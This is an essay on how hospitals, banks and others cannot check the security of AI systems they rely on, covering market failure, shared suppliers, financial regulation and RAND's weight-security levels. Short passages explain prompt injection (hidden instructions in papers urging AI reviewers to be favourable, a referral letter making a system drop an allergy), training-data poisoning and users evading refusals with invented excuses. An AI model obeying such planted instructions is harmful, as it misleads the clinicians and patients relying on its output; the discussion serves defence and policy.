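# Low visibility into the security of AI systems that society relies on

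## The argument and its terms

AI security is the protection of AI systems and their data against theft, tampering, misuse and disruption by attackers. Hospitals, banks, governments and individuals now use AI systems whose security they cannot check themselves, and much of what they know about it comes from the companies that sell the systems. People in computer security, economics and AI policy disagree about how bad this is and what would improve it.

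Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads patients' records and drafts discharge letters. In a month-long trial, products from two suppliers give identical answers at the same speed and price. One supplier encrypts the records, limits access to the system's inner workings to a few staff, and pays specialists to attack it twice a year. The other does none of this. Its engineers share a password, and a copy of every record sits on a server that nobody has checked since the spring. Both suppliers promise excellent security, and the hospital cannot tell from the trial which promise is true.

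The argument that this is a general problem has five steps:

1. Society relies on certain AI systems.
2. The security of those systems can fail, with serious effects.
3. The people and organisations that rely on them cannot check their security.
4. So their trust does not rest on adequate evidence.
5. Disclosure by developers, audits by independent parties and monitoring of systems in use could supply that evidence.

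In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about the most capable general-purpose systems, which they call frontier AI. The conclusion in step 4 concerns only the evidence users have, so it could be true even if every AI system in use were perfectly secure. The move from step 3 to step 4 also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else has done the checking on the users' behalf. Step 5 is a separate claim about remedies, and it could be false even if the other four are true.

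### The system and the people around it

The hospital would be using a model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The input passes through each layer in turn to produce an output, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the trainers want. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them has stolen the product.

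The company that trains a model is its developer. An organisation that uses a developer's model in its own service or work, as the hospital would, is a deployer. The supplier is often a deployer too. If it rents its model from a larger company, it may know as little about that company's security as the hospital knows about the supplier's. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that an audit of a firm that uses another company's model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

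With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights secret and customers reach the model over the internet. All of the most capable models were closed when Rescorla wrote in July 2026, so the hospital would have to send its records to somebody else's computers to use one. If the hospital also lets the system send the letters and book follow-up appointments, the system is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to take a series of actions. Software around the model gives it a list of available tools. The model outputs a request for one, the software runs it and returns the result, often without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An error or a successful attack then results in an action rather than a bad paragraph that a doctor might have caught.

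### Security, safety and reliability

The U.S. Code (2011) gives the standard definition of information security, which it divides into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information, so no outsider reads the hospital's records or copies the weights. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, for instance by changing the model so that it leaves a drug allergy out of the letters. Availability means that the people entitled to use the system can do so when they need it, even while somebody is trying to knock it offline.

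*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the three properties to AI and relates them to the presence of an adversary. It defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm. A self-driving car may be safe on an ordinary road but open to remote hijacking, and a medical system may keep out every intruder but harm patients because of a bias it picked up in training. Reliability, meaning consistent performance under ordinary conditions, differs from both safety and security. The hospital's two candidates are equally reliable, but one is insecure. A closely guarded system that crashes every Monday is secure but unreliable, and a system that recommends the same excessive dose every time is reliable but unsafe.

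An example Lin and colleagues take from communications engineering shows why evidence of reliability is poor evidence of security. A sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and detect errors caused by noise on the line. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Like the checksum, the hospital's trial could have exposed accidental faults, but it didn't test resistance to deliberate attack because no attacker took part.

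The boundaries are not always clear. Rescorla points to users who make an innocent request, are refused, and try again with an invented excuse. They have got past one of the developer's limits without malice, and perhaps without knowing that the limit existed. Calling a system "secure" is also incomplete without naming the attacker, since defences that stop a bored teenager may not delay an intelligence service.

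### What nobody knows and what only the developer knows

Visibility is how much a party that relies on a system can find out and check about its security. It can be low because nobody knows the facts, or because only the developer knows them.

Much of how models behave falls under general ignorance. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, but Rescorla stresses that AI models are unpredictable even to their designers: a model may mishandle an input very similar to ones in its training, and may answer the same question differently at different times. An attacker who can choose the inputs makes this worse. If the hospital asks whether a maliciously written referral letter could make the system leak a record, even the careful supplier can honestly say only that it has not happened in tests.

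Other facts are known inside the company. Its staff can find out who is able to copy the weights, how long the company keeps customers' data, and whether it detected an intruder last year. The hospital has to take the company's word for these. Rescorla writes that once customers hand over their data, they have no real way to verify what happens to it (proof from specialised hardware is a partial exception). The same is true of most online software, but people give AI systems medical and financial details that they might not entrust to another online service.

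Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have a legitimate reason to keep many security details confidential, since attackers could use them. They also describe a conflict of interest, because a company in a hurry to release a product has reason to narrow the scope of its own tests or press for early approval. A careless company may truthfully say that it knows of no intrusion simply because it has never looked for one.

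How much step 5 can help depends on how much of the missing information the developer already has. Disclosure can pass on what the developer knows, and an audit can check it, but neither can supply knowledge that nobody has. Where nobody knows whether an attack would succeed, the best available evidence is a record of how hard competent people have tried to carry it out, along with some account of what would limit the damage.

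### Trust and trustworthiness

Step 4 depends on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill has stressed in discussions of public life. One party gives trust to another, while trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted, and either can exist without the other. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mocks the idea that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Other hospitals that have already signed with a supplier can be wrong too. Before relying on somebody's claims, one needs evidence of their honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand.

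That evidence is hard to get for a reason O'Neill considers fundamental: "the untrustworthy have to try to mask their untrustworthiness". The careless supplier has to hide its shared password and make the same promises as the careful one, so the promises carry almost no information.

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on AI ethics, treats trust as warranted when it accurately reflects the trustworthiness of the technology. Step 4 needs a small addition to this, because trust can be accurate by luck. A hospital that picks the careful supplier by tossing a coin has put its trust in the right place, but it would have trusted the careless one just as readily if the coin had landed the other way. Adequate evidence is evidence that would probably have been different if the security had been bad.

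### Why buyers do not pay for security they cannot see

The market may not solve this problem, even if hospitals that value security are willing to pay careful suppliers more. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed why, using the example of used cars. Only sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons"), so good and bad cars have to sell at one price, and at that price the owners of good cars would rather keep them.

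As an invented example, suppose the hospital would pay $300,000 a year for the secured product and $200,000 for the unsecured one, and that providing them costs the suppliers $270,000 and $180,000. If the hospital could tell the products apart, either could sell at a profit. Because it can't, and thinks a product is equally likely to be secured or unsecured, it will offer at most $250,000, the average of the two values. At that price the careless supplier makes $70,000 and the careful one loses $20,000, so the careful supplier leaves the market or dismisses its specialists. Once hospitals realise that only unsecured products remain, they will pay at most $200,000. The hospital then goes without security that it values at $100,000 and that would have cost $90,000 to provide.

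A better reputation for the industry would not be a stable solution. If hospitals believed that seven in ten suppliers were careful, they would offer $270,000, and careful suppliers would break even. But any one of them could then drop its protections, save $90,000 and still charge the same price. Akerlof argued more generally that when buyers judge by the average, the rewards of good quality go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it.

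With many grades of quality, there may even be no price at which any car sells. In Akerlof's model, the quality *x* of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p* of up to 2, owners offer only the cars whose quality is *p* or less. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody pays *p*. Above a price of 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys at those prices either.

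Ross Anderson brought the idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), using it to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even where there is competition. Anderson and Moore state that software developers in general get no return on strengthening their code, because most users cannot tell good security from bad.

Security is harder to judge after purchase than a used car, because the owner of a bad used car soon finds out. A hospital that goes a year without a known breach may have good defences, no attackers, or a thief whom nobody noticed. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares security products to a burglar alarm. The owner can press the button and hear the beep, but this proves little about whether the alarm would work against a burglar. Hiring a burglar to test it would at best reveal the gaps that burglar found.

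Grigg rejects the lemons account, arguing that sellers of security often know as little as their customers. Both sides then copy their peers' "best practices", which protect them from blame more reliably than from attack. Grigg's evidence is anecdotal, as the essay admits, and for AI the criticism seems about half right. Akerlof's model fits a careless supplier that knows, or could easily find out, that its engineers share a password. Grigg's account fits better for attacks that nobody has yet tried, since neither the supplier nor the customer knows whether the AI model would withstand them.

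*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether information helps people choose AI systems. Participants could make each of a series of decisions themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems of mixed quality. Some saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score, which covered only part of what determined quality. The score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Participants who saw full information avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned about a fifth less than they would have by delegating every decision. The experiment concerned accuracy and data quality, so it bears on security only indirectly, and an honest security score would be much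 harder to produce. The results give some support to step 5, but they also suggest that people may use good evidence badly.

Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to repair such markets, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees and brand names should help the hospital somewhat, because a supplier might agree to pay for any breach or might fear for its reputation. But both depend on the breach being discovered, and compensation does not make a patient's record secret again. Licensing differs because someone other than the buyer checks the security.

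### Aircraft, medicines and other things people cannot inspect

The most serious general objection to the argument is that it seems to prove too much. If being unable to check something were enough to make trust in it unreasonable, hardly any trust would be reasonable, and AI would not be a special case. Airline passengers do not inspect the aircraft and patients do not analyse their tablets, yet few people would call their trust unfounded. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that nearly everyone still drinks tap water, eats supermarket food and takes medicines, including many who tell pollsters that they distrust the suppliers. O'Neill adds that trust is needed because guarantees are always incomplete.

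The reply is that passengers and patients have indirect evidence, because someone with access, expertise and the power to object has inspected these things for them. Brundage and colleagues contrast AI with cars, aircraft and the food supply, which often face more rigorous independent scrutiny, and note that in many cases this scrutiny began only after major disasters.

The objection does require a change to step 3, which should say that people cannot check the security of the AI systems they rely on and that nobody suitable has adequately checked it for them. The argument then depends on how much outside inspection takes place. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But most outside assessment relies on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers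 who grant deeper access can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the assessors publish. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in more assessment being done.

Not every inspection is worth having. Anderson describes how the American government once evaluated security products that it planned to use itself. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory for the evaluation, and so had a motive to look for the most lenient one. An inspector helps the hospital only if they can see enough, understand what they see, and have more to lose from missing a fault than from reporting one. The findings must also reach the hospital in a form that its managers can use, and O'Neill thinks many elaborate systems of accountability fail this test. Even with a good inspector, there is still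 the question of who guards the guardians, which O'Neill thinks has no complete answer. At some point the checking stops and people have to trust. For an airliner, that point comes after several layers of independent inspection, but the hospital, given what it has seen so far, would have to trust the supplier's brochure.

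## How far society relies on AI systems

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but many of them would lose little if the service closed tomorrow. Step 1 of the argument concerns reliance, which means that a failure would do real harm and that people could not quickly manage without the system. Four questions help to separate reliance from mere use:

1. How much of a function passes through the system? A hospital depends more on a system that drafts every discharge letter than on one that a few doctors are trying out.
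2. How long would it take to switch to something else, either another model or the old way of doing the work?
3. What harm would an hour of outage do, and what harm would an hour of corruption do, if the system kept running but gave altered results?
4. How many organisations share the same model, and so might lose it together?

European financial regulators apply similar tests to decide which technology suppliers are critical. They consider a supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and whether suitable alternatives exist, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

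The four questions don't cover confidentiality. Using an AI system can put a person's data at risk of theft even if they don't depend on the system. Someone who pastes their medical history into a chatbot may be able to stop using the chatbot at any time, but a leak would still expose the history.

### Three hard cases

If an office worker's drafting chatbot goes down, the worker can type the email or open a rival's website, so an hour's outage disrupts very little. A corrupted chatbot also does little harm if the worker reads each draft before sending it. Reliance can grow if the employer reorganises work around the chatbot. A claims department might triple the number of letters it expects from each employee because the chatbot writes the first version. Staff could no longer keep up by typing the letters themselves, but they could still switch easily to a rival chatbot. The department would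 then depend heavily on having some chatbot, but hardly at all on any particular developer.

A program containing AI-written code keeps running if the model that wrote the code shuts down, but an attack on the model can leave weaknesses in the program. Suppose a programmer uses a model to write part of a program that thousands of companies install. If an attacker has corrupted the model for an hour, a weakness from that hour could stay in the program for years. Switching models would not remove it. Somebody would have to find and rewrite the faulty code, and each company would have to install the new version.

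The program's users rely mainly on programmers, rather than on the model, when competent programmers read and test the model's code as strictly as they would a colleague's. If nobody does this, users rely on the model's security, even if they have never heard of the model.

Such users are hard to count because they may not know they use AI. A hospital, for example, could tell a survey in good faith that it uses none. According to a study summarised by Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, AI increasingly reaches organisations inside products they buy, without anyone deciding to deploy it. The study, based on reports from security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and IT, also found that these organisations cannot establish where the models in those products came from or who has modified them.

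Reliance on AI is clearest in operations. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to European Central Bank research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If a bank uses an AI fraud detector to check every card payment, an outage would force it within minutes to either stop payments or let them through unchecked. A detector corrupted to ignore one thief's payments would be harder to notice than an outage, because ordinary payments would go through as usual. A replacement could take months to connect and test.

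Even so, the bank may not be relying on an AI developer. Many fraud detectors are fairly simple statistical models that a bank builds and runs itself, so if one failed, other banks would still have theirs. The hospital's letter-writing system comes from an outside supplier, and other hospitals probably use it too. But doctors could write the letters themselves for a day, so an outage would be less dangerous for the hospital than a letter that leaves out an allergy.

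### What the adoption figures measure

According to Eurostat figures cited by EconoTimes, about one in five enterprises in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025. The share had risen by about 6.5 percentage points in a year. This share includes firms that use AI for one minor task as well as firms that use it for their whole business, so it can't be used to answer any of the four questions. American surveys found more AI use in information technology, finance and professional services than in manufacturing. The central bank's researchers caution against comparing such surveys directly because their definitions and populations differ.

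The amount of work people hand over to AI systems is a better clue to how deeply they use them. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot service Claude.ai, tracks how often the system carries out a task itself rather than helping a person to do it. That share of task-related use rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, EconoTimes reports. The figures cover one company's users and are more than a year old, and a person may still have checked the result. But they suggest that the extent of society's reliance on AI systems changes from one year to the next.

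There is less evidence about government's reliance on AI. The defence security chiefs in Clinton's study, like those in the other four sectors, reported that adoption was moving faster than governance, but this gives little indication of how many public services would stop if a model stopped working.

The number of organisations sharing a model may be the hardest thing to find out. The European Central Bank's research describes the suppliers of AI models and cloud computing as a concentrated group. Clinton finds that no mechanism exists to observe how heavily whole sectors depend on the same few models, cloud platforms and data sources. That finding deserves some caution, because the study used AI tools to identify the gaps common to the five sectors' reports. But it fits the problem of embedded AI. A hospital that buys scheduling software from one company and letter-writing software from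 another may be relying on the same model for both without knowing it.

### When many organisations share one system

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run a separate AI system, and that each system has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The expected number of compromised organisations is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Now suppose that all 1,000 share one system with the same 1% chance, and that its compromise affects them all. The expected number is again 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the possible years look very different:

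| Organisations compromised in a year | Chance with separate systems | Chance with one shared system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 99% |
| 1 to 19 | 99.7% | 0 |
| 20 to 999 | 0.3% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | effectively 0 | 1% |

With separate systems, nearly every year brings several failures, and the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 3. The standard deviation rises to about 100 with the shared system. Most years with the shared system bring no failures, which may look like evidence of excellent security, but the chance of at least one total failure over a decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

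Relying on one shared system usually causes more harm on average than relying on separate systems that are equally likely to fail, because organisations need help to recover and that help is limited. As an invented example, suppose that specialists need a week to clean up a compromised organisation and can deal with 50 organisations at a time. With separate systems, about ten organisations a year lose a week each, or ten weeks in total. If the shared system fails, all 1,000 organisations need help at once. The first 50 lose one week, the next 50 lose two, and so on until the last 50 lose twenty, which adds up to 10,500 weeks. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the expected loss is 105 weeks a year, more than ten times the loss with separate systems.

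The shared system would therefore have to be about ten times less likely to fail than each separate one to break even. It could be, since a large developer can afford a security team that a small hospital cannot. But a large developer also attracts more capable attackers, because they gain more from a successful attack.

Real cases fall between the two extremes. Separate systems often contain the same software components, so their failures are not fully independent. Organisations that share a model still have some separate risks. A thief who steals one hospital's password may reach only that hospital's records, while a flaw in the model is present wherever the model runs. Researchers at the European Central Bank found that a common technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. Kenneally (2025) warns in *Artificial Insurance* that common AI models could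 cause losses at thousands of insured organisations at once. This warning rests on judgement because insurers have few AI claims to learn from.

There is more experience of supplier failures in ordinary computing than in AI. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's financial resilience law. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with such suppliers, but that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents. Dependence on suppliers does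 therefore spread failures, though more of those recorded so far have been accidents than attacks.

### How financial regulators oversee critical suppliers

Finance has gone further than most sectors in treating shared suppliers as a risk in themselves. A bank can examine its own contract with a cloud company, but it cannot see how many other banks would fail at the same time if that company did. Regulators can work this out by collecting information from all the banks.

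The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for financial firms on managing technology risk, reporting incidents, testing their resilience and dealing with suppliers. It also lets the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate a supplier as critical. A lead overseer can then demand information from the supplier, inspect it, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

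Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the requirements these regulators can impose, including scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts and incident reports in stages. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies from July 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five financial technology and data suppliers in November.

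Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the DORA criteria in future, but gave no timetable. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

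Regulators oversee at least two AI developers, Google and Microsoft. But the British government designated both as cloud suppliers, and its regime covers only the services on which the financial system depends. It covers a model that a bank rents through one of those clouds only if the model counts as such a service.

Designation would not answer all of a customer's questions either. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services and is not the same as authorising the company. Resilience mostly means keeping a service running and restoring it after a failure, so a resilient supplier could still keep customers' records longer than it promised. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers under both regimes. Suppliers' own suppliers are also a problem. Morgan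 Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that a global outage on the day the European list came out showed how far services depend on a wider network of providers, some of which regulators might reach only through the subcontracting arrangements of the companies on the list.

### The objection that reliance is still shallow

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think step 1 is exaggerated. Four in five EU enterprises used no AI technology in 2025. Only a minority of employees use AI at work every day, and economists have so far measured only small effects on productivity. Customers who dislike one model can switch to another, often in an afternoon. Regulators that identify critical suppliers have not yet listed a specialist AI developer.

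Society can rely on certain AI systems even if few companies use them, because a function can be critical without being common. Few companies process card payments, for example, but nearly every shop needs one that does. Low adoption is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of reliance than against the claim that the whole economy would stop without AI. American surveys found the most AI use in sectors such as finance and information technology, which sell services to the rest of the economy, so a factory that uses no AI may still need a bank and a software supplier that do.

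Productivity figures can understate how much society relies on an AI system, because they measure how much better the system is than what it replaced, not what would happen if it suddenly disappeared. Suppose AI makes a hospital's letter-writing only 2% cheaper, and the hospital then dismisses its typists. The gain would barely show in national statistics, but an outage would remove nearly all of the hospital's capacity to write letters until it could hire people or find another system.

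How easily an organisation can switch AI suppliers depends on what it uses AI for. Switching is easy for drafting an email. A bank that has built a model into its payment checks has to test the replacement on its own data, and the replacement may run on the same cloud as the original. If 1,000 organisations all need the same substitute at once, its supplier may not have enough computing capacity. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions. A firm that has done this and tested its fallback can much more credibly claim not to rely on any one supplier. Even a quick switch will not retrieve records that a thief has already copied.

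## What it means to call an AI system secure

Step 2 of the argument holds that the security of AI systems can fail, with serious effects. Testing this claim requires a definition of failure. Suppose the hospital's supplier protects its model's weights well but leaves patients' records on an open server. Whether its system is secure depends on which of the two is meant.

A complete security claim specifies what the defences protect, from whom, and what chance of failure remains. One example is "A criminal group with a million dollars has less than a 5% chance of copying our weights this year." The chance matters because no defence works every time and attackers can try again. If 20 groups each make one independent attempt in a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

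### What can fail, and who would notice

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing from the developer's systems. The thief can then run the model cheaply, without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that producing about 750 words with a leading model cost less than half a cent, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Only the developer, or the company whose computers it rents, is well placed to notice the theft, and either could miss it. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

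A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rescorla cites Anthropic's report of more than 3 million such exchanges by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. OpenAI was reportedly serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, so copying on that scale could easily go unnoticed in a large developer's ordinary traffic.

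The main worry with training data is tampering. Someone who plants material where a developer will collect it may be able to change how the model behaves, perhaps only in rare circumstances, and the developer and its customers may never notice.

Users' data can leak through a break-in or through misuse by the company that holds it. The company can also disclose it lawfully, as when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. That wasn't a security failure, but it exposed conversations that users may have thought were private. Rescorla gives the example of software that transcribes medical appointments. It involves at least five parties: the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the model's developer and the company that stores the records. The patient may have dealt only with the clinic, and would probably learn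 of a leak at one of the other companies only if that company found it and told somebody.

An agent's instructions are vulnerable because a language model receives them in the same stream of text as the material it is working on. Software marks where one ends and the other begins, but the model can still treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable, though it's unclear whether they worked. If a referral letter contained hidden instructions for the hospital's system to leave out an allergy, the discharge letter would look like any other, though a doctor who knew the patient might notice the omission.

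Every AI system also depends on a supply chain of other people's software, equipment and services. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The maker of a faulty component may learn of the flaw first, but each company that uses the component then has to find out that its own systems contain it.

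An agent holds permissions, such as the right to read a folder or send an email. If an attacker gains control of the agent, the activity log may show only an authorised account taking permitted actions. Rescorla recommends assuming that the model is as malicious as possible, then asking what it could do with the permissions it has. For example, a hospital agent that can open every record and send email could leak all the records, while one that can only draft letters could spoil a letter.

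### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale for the security of model weights that developers and researchers still use. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
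| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, tests by elite outside attackers |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters |

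To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned the defence against a method to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker.

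Several of the measures slow theft down. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the building can greatly delay their theft. Copying a terabyte out takes under 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives somebody time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

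The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In a hypothetical system where each layer stops 90% of attacks, two independent layers let through one attack in 100, and four let through one in 10,000. But if one administrator holds the keys to all four, the layers are not independent, because an attacker could get past them all by bribing that person.

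RAND's levels give no numerical chance of failure. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A customer can therefore rely on an SL4 label more as a sign of the security a developer aimed for than of the security it achieved.

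The scale is also narrow, because RAND considered only the theft of weights and deliberately left out tampering, outages and misuse by customers. A developer could reach SL5 and still fail to protect its users' conversations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the research ideas behind models and lists 44 ways to steal them. Those ideas are harder to protect than weights, because some can leak in a brief conversation.

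RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI developers and government partners, focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

A system can also move down the scale without anyone weakening it, because defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. RAND's 2024 report treated access to many undiscovered software flaws as something that distinguished states from other attackers. By July 2026, Rescorla had reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that openly available models had shown similar abilities.

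### What developers claim in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 developers' policies include provisions on securing model weights. Google and Anthropic use RAND's security levels to describe their aims, but attach conditions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or weapons of mass destruction. This means SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully replace one of Google's AI research teams. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. Google may accept a lower level if, for example, its security at least matches what others apply to similar models.

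Google stops at SL2+ for weapons because it thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. That is less reassuring if a more capable thief sells the weights or posts them online. As evidence, the framework cites penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into Google's systems, but does not report any results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the company's ASL-3 protections, which it introduced as protection for model weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic thinks the industry needs security roughly at SL4 for models that could substitute for rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. It does not commit to reaching SL4 alone because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, it thinks a developer that accepted such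 burdens by itself might fall behind less careful rivals. Its previous policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its security practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. While preparing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It also said it had expanded tests of its safeguards and security controls. Customers also need to know the results of those tests.

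*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, gives an outside estimate of about SL3 for the leading companies. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The breach doesn't refute the estimate, because using a model is different from copying its weights, but it illustrates that a security level for weights indicates little about the security of the rest of a system.

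### Testing the claim "our weights are protected against organised crime"

A developer could call its AI system secure in good faith and mean any of several things. RAND distinguishes five settings in which model weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, service to the public, and use on customers' premises. The claim may be true in only some of these settings.

"Organised crime" is ambiguous too, because criminals can bribe employees. The policy behind ASL-3, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covered organised cybercrime groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic changed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state (Anthropic 2026). The standard therefore might or might not cover a gang that recruits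 a skilled engineer.

Once the developer has settled what it means, most of the useful evidence corresponds to measures that RAND lists for SL3, with a few from SL4:

| Question | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | An outsider searches for unlisted copies and finds none | A forgotten copy turns up on a researcher's laptop |
| Who can copy them? | Records show that two people approved every sensitive access | One employee can copy them alone |
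| Would anyone notice a theft? | Staff try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size, and alarms stop them | The dummy file gets out |
| Could a bribed employee help? | Expert testers fail even when they start with an employee's access | They succeed |
| Are suppliers as careful? | Outsiders have tested the companies that host the weights | A host's staff can reach the weights unobserved |
| Has it happened already? | Investigators search complete logs and find no intrusion | They find one, or the logs are too patchy to tell |

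*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* bases its criticism on the question about suppliers. It argues that weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand spies inside the companies that host its models. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the post. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the hosts' employees can access.

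A few failed break-ins are weak evidence that an AI system is secure. Suppose five teams, each as skilled as the criminals, attack independently and all fail. If each attack had a 45% chance of success, five straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a 5% chance of success with the same confidence would take 59 straight failures, and no developer is likely to pay for 59 elite teams. How far each team got therefore matters more than how many failed. A team that found nothing in three months with full access to the design provides better evidence than one that gave up after a week with no inside access. A single success refutes the claim that the system is secure until the developer fixes the weakness and tests again.

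### Tests of safeguards and hidden instructions

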